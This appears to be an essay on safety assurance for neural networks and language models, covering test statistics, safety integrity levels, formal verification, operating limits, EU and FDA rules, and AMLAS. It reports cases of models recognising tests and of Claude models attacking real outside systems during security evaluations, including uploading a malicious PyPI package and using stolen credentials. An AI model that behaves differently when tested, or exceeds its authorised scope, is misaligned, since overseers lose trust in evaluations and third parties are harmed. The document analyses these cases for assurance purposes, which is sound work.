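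The limit is less severe for systems that rarely have to act. Butler and Finelli calculated that testers could reach the one-in-a-billion target in about 16 months if a system receives one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test. But flight control systems and pedestrian detectors receive ten or more inputs a second.

A target of one critical failure per billion hours is not unreasonable. Littlewood and Strigini note that at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. A large aircraft also has many critical systems.

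### Why good development counts for less with a network

Standards bodies responded by asking for evidence about how people developed the software. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that this evidence would be enough. If a development method has succeeded all n times it was used, and nobody knew anything about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 20 successes, the next product still has a 1 in 22 chance of missing its target. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it treats all the projects as alike, and engineers have no good measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

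Daniels and Tudor find the record since then more reassuring. By 2021, about 27,000 commercial jets were in service. In nearly 30 years, nobody had attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to software that was developed under the aviation guidance but failed to implement its requirements correctly. This is good evidence that the process works for the kind of software it was written for.

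The requirements were less reliable. On 14 September 1993, an Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw. Its software correctly implemented a requirement that the thrust reversers and ground spoilers deploy only when both main landing-gear legs carried weight. This requirement delayed their deployment and contributed to the overrun.

A trained network benefits much less from this record because its makers have neither a readable structure nor complete requirements to review, and requirements were the weak point even in aviation. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that rigorous mathematical checking is practical only if engineers design the system for it. Developers choose most network architectures for accuracy rather than ease of checking.

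Engineers also gain confidence in an ordinary product by changing a trusted design a little at a time. They can't gain confidence this way when they retrain a neural network, because retraining can change nearly every weight.

Littlewood and Strigini were not satisfied with the evidence for ordinary software either. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they called it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still could not agree on how dependable a system becomes when people follow the practices for a given SIL.

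### Whether AI needs a safety integrity level

*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) argues that an AI system needs a safety integrity level (SIL) whenever it performs a safety task that would otherwise need one. Engineers set the level by asking what would happen if the control system misbehaved, treating it as a closed box that could contain a relay, a program or a neural network. Braband and Schäbe, who work for Siemens Mobility and the testing company TÜV Rheinland, would expect a SIL for automated driving and for nursing robots that carry patients, but normally not for an assistance system that a person can always override. This exception is too generous if the person might not be paying attention, as happened in the Tempe crash.

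It is harder to say how a network could meet its safety integrity level (SIL). In lecture notes on IEC 61508 (2026), Mary Ann Lundteigen of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology writes that the current edition does not permit AI, partly because AI lacks an explicit specification and code that anyone can review. The standard advises against AI for fault correction from SIL 2 upwards, but Braband and Schäbe take this to apply only to AI that reconfigures a control system after a fault, not to AI that does the controlling.

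They propose that engineers treat the network's errors as random and count them against the allowance for random hardware failures. For example, a continuous SIL 2 function must have fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. If the hardware used half of this allowance, the network could use the other half, and its makers would need about 6 million failure-free hours to support the claim that it stays within that limit.

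Daniels and Tudor reject this way of treating software. DO-178C also warns against using software levels as if they were failure rates. In Pai's terms, a network can still have a failure probability, which is the chance that it receives an image it gets wrong. But the 6 million hours are then evidence about one network in one environment, and the network's makers couldn't reuse the figure elsewhere as they could a switch's failure rate.

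Braband and Schäbe do not expect many developers to accumulate enough hours. They give 300 million hours for SIL 4, a tenth of the figure in the standard's table, because they use the most lenient failure rate in the SIL 4 band. They consider even that hard to achieve, and conclude that assessors must analyse the mathematical model inside the AI system. In their example, a system sorts objects into "left" and "right" using one measurement. The measurements in each group follow a bell curve, so an assessor can calculate how often the system will misclassify an object. No one has an equivalent description of street scenes, so applying the proposal to a pedestrian detector would require knowing how the detector works internally, which testing was supposed to make unnecessary.

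### A target that testers can reach

Testing is more useful when the target is modest. For the aircraft system that warns pilots about "No Entry" signs, Pai derives a requirement for the network from the limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000. The component confirms a sign only if the network finds it in at least six of the 12 images. If misses in different images were independent, the network could miss the sign in 12.4% of images before the component reached its limit. Pai sets the requirement at 10% to leave a margin.

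The testers then need enough images to tell 10% from 12.4%. Pai uses a standard inequality for the number of independent samples:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest acceptable gap between the measured and true miss rates, and δ is the chance of a larger gap. With ε = 0.012, half the margin, and δ = 0.001, the result is about 26,400 images, which a team could realistically collect.

The team could also test the whole component directly, which would avoid assuming that misses in the 12 images are independent. By the 3/p rule, it would need about 15,000 separate approaches to a sign without a missed warning for 95% confidence.

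The target is this modest only because pilots also watch for the signs. A detector whose failure would probably kill someone would have to meet the targets in the SIL table.

### How the assumptions fail

The formula 3/p is valid only under four conditions, each of which can fail: testers draw their cases from real use, the trials are independent, the component stays the same, and someone can reliably judge each output.

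Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) show in *CUBICS* how much the mix of cases matters. They tested an image detector based on a recent version of YOLO, a widely used type of network, on a large collection of driving images. It found 65% of the people marked in them, an average that looks very precise because it comes from almost 25,000 examples. But in fog at dawn or dusk it found only 5 of 22 people, and Herd and colleagues estimate its success rate there at 25%. If 30% of a town's encounters happened in such conditions and the rest matched the average, the overall rate would fall to about 53%.

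These rates apply to single images, and many of the people the detector missed may have been far away, so the rates do not show how many people a car would hit. The fog estimate is also based on only 22 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 45%. Herd and colleagues therefore estimate the rate separately for each combination of weather and time of day, and weight each estimate by how often that combination occurs. An engineer can then see where the detector is weak and where there are too few cases to tell. But this works only for conditions that someone has thought to separate. If nobody records whether a pedestrian is on a crosswalk, the average will hide a detector's reliance on the stripes.

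Independence fails most obviously with video. A camera that takes 20 images a second produces 26,400 images in 22 minutes, but they may show only a few dozen people. Driving past the same cyclist every morning also adds little new evidence.

In ordinary software, past events can also change the chance of failure. Daniels and Tudor describe a program that counts its own runs, works 65,535 times in a row, and fails on the next run because the counter overflows. A program that mishandles leap days could run from 1 March 2016 to 28 February 2020, which is 35,040 hours, and fail the next day. A pedestrian detector that processes each image separately has no such memory, so in this respect it suits the formula better than many ordinary programs. A language model that keeps notes between tasks lacks this advantage.

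The component also has to stay the same throughout the test. Daniels and Tudor point out that 10,000 hours without a failure are much better evidence than 10,000 hours with ten failures that programmers have since fixed. No known faults remain in either case, but the ten failures suggest that more will follow. Developers often retrain a network after finding a failure, and they then have to start counting again unless they can show that the earlier results still apply.

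Finally, someone has to decide whether each output was right. A tester can work out the correct answer for the simple interlock from its written rule, but the correct answers for the detector come from people who marked the images. Suppose they overlook 1 person in 1,000, perhaps someone in dark clothes against a hedge, and the detector misses half of the people they overlooked. The detector then misses at least 1 person in 2,000, and none of these misses appear in the test results. Testing on more images marked in the same way would not reveal them.

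Checking a language model's output can take a long time. A hospital that wants to show that fewer than 1 summary in 1,000 leaves out an allergy must check about 3,000 summaries and find no such omission. If a doctor takes ten minutes to compare each summary with the patient's record, that is 500 hours. A second model could do the comparison faster, but language models tend to make the same mistakes as each other.

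Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts had therefore moved from the number of tests to whether people could trust the test equipment and the method of judging results. The same doubts apply to simulated streets, where a detector can run for millions of hours without encountering a kind of pedestrian that the simulator's makers left out.

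### Models that recognise tests

Even well-chosen tests can mislead if the component behaves differently during testing. In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had put software in its diesel cars that recognised emissions tests, partly from the position of the steering wheel. The cars ran cleanly in the laboratory but polluted far more on the road. Volkswagen's engineers programmed this behaviour deliberately, but a language model could acquire something similar in training without anyone intending it.

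The effect on the formula is easy to calculate. Suppose a model fails with probability p in real use, recognises a share r of the tests, and never fails in a test that it recognises. It then fails in only (1 − r)p of all tests, so the number of failure-free tests needed becomes

n ≈ 3 / ((1 − r)p)

If the model recognises 90% of the tests, the assessor needs ten times as many as it would if the model recognised none. If the model recognises all of them, no number is enough. The assessor usually doesn't know what share of the tests the model recognises, and so can't correct for it.

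In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well language models could tell tests from real use. They showed several leading models transcripts of both kinds and asked how likely each transcript was to come from a test. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would rank the test higher about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Models have become much more capable since then, so the 83% figure is probably too low for current ones.

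Recognising a test matters only if it changes how the model behaves. The promise experiment with OpenAI's o3 showed that a model's beliefs about its grader can change its behaviour a great deal. Developers can make tests harder to recognise by replaying real users' requests. This works well for tasks such as summarising a document, but it is much harder when the model has to act, because testers must also build convincing copies of the email accounts, files and websites it would use.

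### What formal verification can prove

Engineers could avoid sampling if they could prove that a network behaves correctly for every input in a range. The basic method is to calculate with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose a neuron computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Its result must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. A verification program passes such ranges through every layer. If the lowest possible output is above the level at which the car brakes, the car will brake for every image in the range, including untested ones.

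The ranges tend to become too wide as they pass through the layers, because the simplest calculation assumes every neuron can take its worst value at the same time. The program can narrow them by analyzing the cases where a neuron is on and off separately, but in the worst case each additional neuron doubles the number of cases.

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford applied an early method of this kind to 45 small networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Each had 300 neurons and only five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and both aircraft's speeds. One rule was that the network must not advise that the way is clear when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. They proved this for nearly all the networks, and found inputs for which networks broke some of the other rules. A proof of such a rule is better than any number of test flights because it covers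 every combination of inputs within the stated limits.

Later programs can handle much larger networks. In an annual competition for such programs, entrants have proved some properties of an image classifier with about 138 million weights. Published proofs for transformers, the kind of network behind language models, have mostly been for small ones.

For image networks, the property is usually robustness to small changes. Starting from one image x₀, the program tries to prove that the network gives the same answer for every image x in which no pixel differs from x₀ by more than a small amount ε:

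|xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

Verifying a network against small pixel changes covers slightly brighter or noisier copies of one photograph of a pedestrian, but not a photograph in which she stands two steps to the left, because moving her changes many pixels by a large amount. Researchers can also verify networks against some rotations and lighting changes, but they need a formula for each kind of change, and nobody has one for every way a pedestrian can look.

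Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a proof about software applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and that this description may not match reality. With neural networks, even the arithmetic can differ, because some verification programs calculate with exact numbers while the computer running the network rounds them. Researchers have used such rounding differences to find inputs that violate a supposedly proven property.

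A robustness proof is also evidence of safety only if the network's answer to the original image is right. Given a photograph of a woman crossing away from the stripes, the program might prove that the crosswalk detector's output stays close to 0.2 for every slightly altered copy. The detector would then pass the robustness check even though the car would fail to brake for her in all of these cases.

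## Operating limits and change after approval

Every test result and proof holds only under certain conditions, so regulators approve a component for a stated job within stated limits. A landing-gear switch, for example, might be rated for −55 °C to 85 °C and 100,000 operations. If a mechanic replaces it, the new switch is made from the same drawing and has the same part number, so the approval still applies. The makers of a trained network may not know its limits, and each retraining produces a different network.

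### The operational design domain

In automated driving, engineers call these limits the operational design domain. SAE International, which publishes standards for vehicles, defines it as the conditions under which a driving automation system is "specifically designed to function". SAE reserves the term for systems that drive continuously, but the makers of an emergency brake need the same kind of list. For the pedestrian detector it might look like this:

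| Condition | Limit | How the car checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Daylight, at least 1,000 lux | Light sensor |
| Weather | Dry or light rain, no fog or snow | Rain sensor and weather reports |
| Speed | 50 km/h on a dry road, 40 km/h on a wet one | Wheel sensors |
| Road type | City streets with a speed limit of 50 km/h or less | Map and satellite positioning |

If any check fails, the system has to switch off and warn the driver.

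Engineers can derive the speed limits from the brakes. Suppose again that someone steps into view 25 metres ahead and that the brakes take 0.3 seconds to bite. A car travelling at speed v, with braking deceleration a, needs this distance to stop:

d = 0.3v + v²/(2a)

With a at 7 m/s² on a dry road and 5 m/s² on a wet one, and a camera that takes 20 images a second, the results are:

| Speed and road | Distance to stop | Distance left over | Images the camera takes in that distance |
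|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h, dry | 17.9 m | 7.1 m | 10 |
| 60 km/h, dry | 24.8 m | 0.2 m | 0 |
| 50 km/h, wet | 23.5 m | 1.5 m | 2 |
| 40 km/h, wet | 15.7 m | 9.3 m | 16 |

The detector's contract allowed it to miss a person in five consecutive images. At 60 km/h on a dry road, or 50 km/h on a wet one, the car would hit someone even if the detector met the contract.

### Where the network is reliable

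The engineers limited operation to daylight without a calculation to support that limit. They chose daylight because people see well in it, and they hoped the network did too.

This reasoning works for the switch because the limit is on temperature, and cold makes the switch fail by stiffening its grease. The crosswalk detector fails when there are no white stripes. It gives a probability of only 0.2 to a woman crossing between two junctions at noon, on a dry city street, in front of a car doing 40 km/h, even though these conditions are within every limit in the table. It might well detect a man on a floodlit crosswalk at midnight, which is outside the limits.

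Adding "pedestrians on crosswalks only" to the list of operating limits would not help. A company can choose where and when its cars operate, but not where people walk. The car couldn't check the condition either, because it would have to detect a pedestrian before it could determine that the pedestrian was outside a crosswalk.

The image classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues trained show the same mismatch on real data. They did far worse on photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings than on ordinary photographs, yet a person asked to describe their operating range would probably have said "clear photographs of everyday objects", which covers both kinds.

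Engineers could try to map the reliable region by testing every combination of conditions. Four levels of light, four kinds of weather, five bands of speed and five types of road make 400 combinations. By the 3/p rule, they would need 300 encounters without a miss in each combination, or 120,000 in all, to show that the detector misses fewer than 1 person in 100 in each. Ten more yes-or-no features, such as dark clothes or a pushchair, would multiply this by 1,024, to about 123 million. So the engineers have to leave some features out, and they are likely to leave out stripes, because people don't need stripes to recognise a pedestrian.

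### When users choose the task

A hospital that uses a language model to summarise patient records can write a reasonable list of limits: records in English, adult patients, no more than 30 pages, and a doctor who reads each summary before signing it. A simple program can check the language and the length.

The developer that sells the model to everyone can't do this. The model accepts any text up to a maximum length, and the user chooses the task. The software enforces the maximum length, but staying within it doesn't ensure good answers. Developers also publish policies that forbid certain uses, such as making weapons, but the model can still handle a permitted use badly.

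Human categories can also mislead here, as they did with daylight. The models that researchers fine-tuned on insecure code gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, and did so more often when a question's format resembled the training data. A ban on programming questions would not have prevented those answers, and an operator is unlikely to have thought of limiting question format in advance.

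### Intended purpose in European law

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, relies heavily on stated limits of use. Ferrario (2026) explains in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* that the Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions stated in the provider's documentation. A system is high-risk if its purpose is on the Act's list, which includes border control and access to education. It is also high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts, or is itself such a product. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show that it meets requirements on risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. Cars have their own approval laws, so these rules affect the pedestrian detector only indirectly.

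The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amendment from July 2026, gave the provider's intentions more weight. According to its recitals, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Functions that serve only convenience, user assistance or efficiency do not count. This resembles the theory that an artifact's function is whatever its designer meant it to do, and it has the same weakness. A company that sells a camera for holding lift doors open could describe it as a convenience, even though passengers would also rely on it to keep the doors from closing on them.

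For general-purpose models, the Act's duties apply to the model itself, because developers have no single use to declare. The developer must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for large-scale risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. None of these duties requires a developer to state the conditions under which the model is reliable.

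If a company then puts such a model to a high-risk use, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency, it takes on the provider's duties for the resulting system. This is reasonable, since the company is the first party with a definite purpose to assess, but it usually knows much less about the model than the developer does. Ferrario would like providers to document the roles people give a chatbot, such as therapist, and the uses that do not comply, as well as the technical function of generating text.

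The law firm CMS attributes the amendment's delays to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The main dates are now:

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| First prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| High-risk uses on the Act's list | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

In December 2026, therefore, the rules for general-purpose models apply, while the high-risk requirements that depend on intended purpose do not.

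### A limit that nobody enforced

Operators sometimes assume that a limit holds without checking it. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. In each test, the model had to retrieve a piece of secret text from a practice machine. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems were part of the test.

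Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it recognised they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

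Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed three of the cases, which the company then regarded as closer to operational failures. Anthropic now also blames the models for acting recklessly and for explaining away evidence that the systems were real. When researchers replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 case with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous.

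Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. A sentence in a prompt cannot enforce that isolation in the way a car's light sensor can enforce a daylight-only limit by switching the detector off at dusk.

### Learned AI and learning AI

Approval can also lapse because the component changes. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes learned AI, which is fixed once it is in service, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. The pedestrian detector is learned AI because its makers fix the weights before they install it. It would be learning AI if each car adjusted the detector's weights after every trip.

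The FAA expects to fit learned AI into its existing system. Before approval, the developer has to consider the whole range of conditions the product will meet during its life. If conditions later move outside that range, the aircraft's ordinary programme for monitoring safety in service deals with the change. The developer may collect data in flight and train a better version, but each new version has to go through safety assurance, which limits how often updates can appear.

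Nobody can assess every version of an AI that keeps learning in service, since there may be a new one after each flight. Engineers would have to assess the learning process itself, or build checks into the aircraft. The FAA treats this as a research topic and suggests that it may require new regulations, such as repeated certification. Its caution seems right, because such a system may learn something false.

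Some language models fit neither description well. Suppose the hospital's model has fixed weights but keeps a file of notes on doctors' preferences, which it reads before each task. The hospital tests it in October, when the file is empty. By March the file has 200 pages, and one of them records that a certain doctor likes short summaries, so the model now leaves old allergies out of that doctor's summaries. The model is still learned AI under the FAA's definition if one looks only at the weights, but its behaviour has changed in service. An assessor would have to treat the notes as part of the system, and either freeze them or test how the model adds to them.

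### Whether a retrained network is still the approved one

The strictest view is that a regulator has approved only one particular file of weights. Engineers can check whether a file is the approved one by computing its hash, a short code that changes if any number in the file changes. The general principle, which philosophers call mereological essentialism, is that an object stays the same only as long as it keeps all its parts. It implies that a car with a new tyre is a different car, which most people would deny. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, rejects the principle as too strict because it implies that only things that never change can persist.

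Ferrario starts instead from a 2009 account by Massimiliano Carrara and Pieter Vermaas. They identify an artifact by its function, its operational principle (how its parts work together to perform the function) and its normal configuration (the arrangement that engineers agree best embodies the principle). An aeroplane and a rocket both fly, but on different principles, so they are not the same artifact. Two thrust-reverser interlocks could be the same artifact even if their switches come from different suppliers.

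This account needs something that a trained network lacks. There is no agreed arrangement of weights for finding pedestrians, and many different networks do it equally well. Ferrario also thinks that what counts as working correctly depends on where people use a system. He therefore replaces the principle and the configuration with two other things. The trustworthiness profile is the list of commitments that the system has to keep, such as "accuracy above 90%". The trustworthiness level, τ, is a score for how well it is keeping them. A system x at time t₁ is the same system at time t₂ if and only if:

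- it has the same technical function at both times
- it has the same profile at both times
- τ(t₁) = τ(t₂)

In his simplest example, accuracy is the only commitment. The level is 1 if accuracy is at least 90%, 0.5 if it is between 70% and 90%, and 0 below that. Small changes in accuracy therefore don't create a new system.

Suppose engineers retrain the pedestrian detector and the share of people it finds falls from 96% to 93%. Its level is still 1, so it counts as the same detector under the criterion, although nearly every weight may have changed. But the same drop could occur if 3% of pedestrians use wheelchairs and the new network misses all of them, whereas the old one found them all. The criterion would detect this only if the profile included a separate commitment about wheelchair users.

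Conversely, if the company moves its cars to a city where half the pedestrians cross away from crosswalks, the share of pedestrians that the crosswalk detector finds falls from about 95% to about half. The level drops from 1 to 0, so by Ferrario's criterion the approved detector no longer exists, even though its weights haven't changed. This is odd metaphysics but a rather good rule for safety approvals, because an approval based on tests in one city should not automatically hold in another.

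One of Ferrario's own examples is hard to reconcile with his formula. A fitness app gets worse because of a bug, and its engineers replace the model and restore the old level of performance. He concludes that the app did not persist, so the company may sell it as new. Yet the function, profile and level are the same before the bug and after the repair, so the formula counts it as the same app. He mentions a continuous path connecting the two times, which might exclude such cases, but the formula sets no limit on how far the level may fall between them.

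Safety engineers want to know whether a retrained network is the same as the approved one so that they can decide whether the old evidence still applies. But under this criterion, they can't find out without running new tests to measure the retrained network's level.

### What the AI Act counts as a new system

Ferrario argues in his 2026 paper that the AI Act already contains a rule for changes after approval. The assessment before sale sets the system's purpose and requirements, and monitoring afterwards checks that the system still meets them. If a provider makes a "substantial modification", the system legally becomes a new one and needs a new assessment. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the intended purpose.

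Ferrario's example is a system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of a respiratory disease mainly affects older people, so the patients no longer resemble the training data. The provider retrains the model overnight for about a month, adds constraints to make it fairer to different age groups, and changes how it explains its decisions. The hospital's own engineers make further changes without the provider's direct oversight. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists that it is the same system, but many doctors disagree. By Ferrario's criteria, the doctors are probably right unless the provider had planned for the fairness constraints and the new explanations, because these changed the profile.

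The Act offers no comparable test for whether two systems are the same at a given moment. The provider in the example has sold licences to twelve institutions. If each has retrained its copy differently, a fault in one may or may not exist in the others, so the provider lacks the basis a manufacturer has for recalling a whole batch of switches after finding a cracked one.

Ferrario recommends a combined score, so that a temporary fall in one quality does not force a new assessment while the others remain high. He compares this with Euro NCAP's star ratings for cars. That comparison weakens his recommendation, because Euro NCAP also requires a minimum result in each area, so a high score for protecting passengers cannot make up for a very low score for protecting pedestrians. A safety case for a network needs the same kind of minimum for every group of people the network might miss.

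The July amendment raises the question of whether retraining counts as a design change. High-risk systems already on the market when the new rules begin to apply are mostly exempt unless they later undergo "significant changes in their designs" (European Union lawmakers set a separate deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities). Retraining usually changes the weights but not the architecture or the objective, which are the parts people designed. On a narrow reading, a provider could therefore retrain an exempt system for years without changing its design. Ferrario classes retraining as redesign, and if courts agree, one significant round of retraining could end the exemption.

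### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers request approval for future changes to a device when they request approval for the device itself. Congress gave the agency this power in December 2022. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan for such changes include three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The current version dates from August 2025. According to Healthcare Dive, the FDA has authorised plans through all three of its main approval routes.

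A plan for a network that detects diabetic eye disease might read as follows:

- **Change:** retrain the network to accept pictures from one new type of camera.
- **Protocol:** test it on pictures from clinics that supplied no training data, including 1,000 diseased eyes for each type of camera. Release it only if it finds at least 90% of them for every type.
- **Risks:** the network may get worse on the old cameras, so the company keeps the previous version ready to restore.

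If the retrained network finds 93% on the new camera but 88% on an old one, the company cannot release it under the plan. A change that fails the plan's criteria or falls outside the plan needs a new submission, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr. All changes must stay within the device's intended use. A regulatory specialist notes in *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) that the FDA recommends including only a limited number of changes in a plan.

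The fixed minimum of 90% prevents small losses from accumulating across updates. If the protocol instead allowed each version to be one percentage point worse than the last, eight updates could all pass while the share of cases the network finds fell from 93% to 85%. The FDA applies a related safeguard to competitors that seek clearance by showing that their device is equivalent to an older one. They must compare it with the older device as it was before any changes under that device's plan.

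The guidance also covers devices that update themselves, a capability the FAA still treats as a research topic. The two positions are closer than they look, because the FDA requires the manufacturer to describe the changes and the tests beforehand. It approves a procedure along with the product, much as IEC 61508 relies on how people develop software. In both cases the regulator needs grounds for believing that the procedure will catch a bad result. For the eye-disease network, the grounds are the test pictures. If none come from patients with cataracts, an update could make the network worse for those patients and still pass.

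Such a plan works best when the same company controls the model and knows what it wants to change. Ferrario doubts that any provider can anticipate all permissible changes, especially for generative systems. A hospital that rents a language model is in an even weaker position, because the developer decides when to replace it. If the developer released a new version every two months and the hospital repeated its 500-hour check of summaries each time, the checking would take 3,000 hours a year, more than one full-time doctor could do.

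## What can stand in for knowledge of the design

The hospital has to repeat so many checks because their results are most of what it knows about the model. Makers of vaccines and roof timbers also work with things nobody designed part by part, but they have other grounds for confidence. A vaccine maker controls every step of production, and a sawmill measures every board. If a component might still behave unsafely, engineers can add a simpler device that stops it from doing harm. Developers of neural networks have borrowed all of these methods, with mixed success.

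### Controlling the process

In 1901, thirteen children in St Louis died of tetanus after doctors gave them diphtheria antitoxin from an infected horse. The next year, Congress required the makers of such products to hold a licence and admit federal inspectors. Regulators still approve a biological product together with its manufacturing process, because tests on the finished product can miss a lot.

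Suppose one dose in 10,000 of a killed-virus vaccine still contains live virus. By the 3/p rule, a laboratory would have to use up about 30,000 doses in testing to be reasonably sure of finding any. Knowledge of the process gives a better argument. If each day in formaldehyde reduces the amount of live virus to a tenth, nine days reduce it to a billionth, and the laboratory can calculate this without having to detect the virus that remains.

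Jonas Salk's polio vaccine relied on this kind of reasoning, and in 1955 that reasoning failed. At Cutter Laboratories in California, clumps of material seem to have shielded some of the virus from the formaldehyde, so the last of it died more slowly than Salk's straight-line graph predicted. The safety tests used samples too small to detect the surviving virus. The vaccine gave about 40,000 people mild polio, paralysed about 200 and killed ten. Regulators then required better filtering, larger samples and a run of good batches.

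The evidence that a vaccine works comes from trials on people. Process control gives regulators a reason to believe that later batches resemble the ones in the trial. Network developers rarely need process control to show that copies match, since every copy of the weights is identical. They use it to argue that the original network is good. That is harder to show, because a developer who applies a careful procedure to new data for a new task has no earlier trial to rely on.

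### AMLAS, stage by stage

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes one of the most detailed processes for assuring the safety of trained networks. At the end of each of its six stages, engineers fill in part of an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They draw the argument as a tree, with the claim that the network meets its safety requirements at the top, supporting claims below it, and test results and records at the bottom.

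The engineers begin with the safety requirements for the whole car and decide which of them the network has to meet. At this stage they state the requirements without mentioning any technology. In one example, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the component must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing, in their correct positions. The requirement can be less strict if a conventional component or a person shares the work. The engineers have to show that they divided the work correctly in the assurance case for the whole car, because this is an assumption in the AMLAS argument.

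In the second stage, they turn this requirement into measurable quantities. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the network should detect people with an accuracy of at least 0.93 and place them within 5 pixels of their true position, whatever their pose. Experts then review the figures, or engineers simulate a component that meets them and check whether the simulated car stays safe.

The third stage concerns data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Images from a drone would not be relevant to a camera behind a windscreen. To check completeness, the engineers list the ways in which scenes can vary. For a network that reads 43 kinds of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction give

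43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations

The engineers can then look for combinations of conditions with no data, such as a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. The data's accuracy depends on the people who label it. In one study of eye scans, a model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists settled each label by discussion instead of by majority vote. Unbalanced data was the problem with a model for predicting kidney failure, because 93.6% of its training data came from men.

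Developers get one set of data for training and another for their own tests. A separate team collects a third set and hides it from them. If the developers knew which images the network had failed on, they could train it to handle those images without fixing the wider weakness.

In the fourth stage, the developers train several candidate networks, test them and choose one. They keep a log of their reasons for choosing an architecture, setting a threshold or stopping training. This log is the closest thing in the process to a designer's notebook, but it doesn't include an explanation of the weights.

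The separate team takes over in the fifth stage and tries to make the network fail. It might test the network on an icy road in fog and rain, with the headlights on full beam and a vehicle approaching on the wrong side. Hawkins and colleagues also allow mathematical proof, but want engineers to explain what the result means for driving. A proof that the network's answer stays the same when each pixel changes by 0.06 is little evidence of how the network will perform in rain.

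In the last stage, engineers install the network, monitor whether the assumptions still hold, and design the rest of the car to tolerate errors. For example, if a network is right in 80% of images, the car can use the majority result from five images, which is right 94% of the time if the errors are independent. This doesn't help when the network misses the same person in every image.

The crosswalk detector could easily pass an AMLAS assessment. The example requirement concerns people at crossings, and a detector that relies on white stripes might meet it. If the car must also brake elsewhere, someone has to list distance from a crosswalk as one of the ways scenes vary. The separate team might think of this if the developers don't, and the records show who judged the list complete. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, which applies AMLAS to an emergency brake for pedestrians, counts 34 items of evidence.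 These give an assessor plenty to question, but none of them explains how the weights produce the output.

### A vehicle that passed its first tests

AMLAS mainly covers networks that learn from labelled examples before installation. In reinforcement learning, a network produces much of its own data by acting, so nobody can inspect a finished data set beforehand. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces AMLAS's three data sets with plans for training, the developers' tests and independent verification. The data requirements apply instead to the simulator and the training routine. For instance, the simulator must behave like the real world, and the routine must expose the network to enough different situations.

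They tried this on a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal before its energy runs out, spend little time in eight unsafe zones and avoid an obstacle. The developers and the verification team each tested it from random starting positions, and the verification team then added 250 missions that began close to the obstacle.

| Result | Requirement | Developers' test | Verification, random starts | Verification, starts near the obstacle |
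|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 in a mission | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Missions that hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed both general tests and failed the targeted one, so Imrie and colleagues recommend revising the plans. This is a good reason to have a separate team with its own ideas about where to look. The team also had an advantage over anyone testing the crosswalk detector, because the requirements named the obstacle.

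The example is less convincing as a model of how to judge results. The second requirement limits the time in unsafe zones on every mission, but the table compares that limit with an average. The average was 16 steps, but many missions could have spent 30 steps in unsafe zones. The developers' 60.2% success rate comes from 1,000 missions, so it is uncertain by about three percentage points either way, and a vehicle that really succeeded only 58% of the time could have passed.

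### Learning assurance and the car specification

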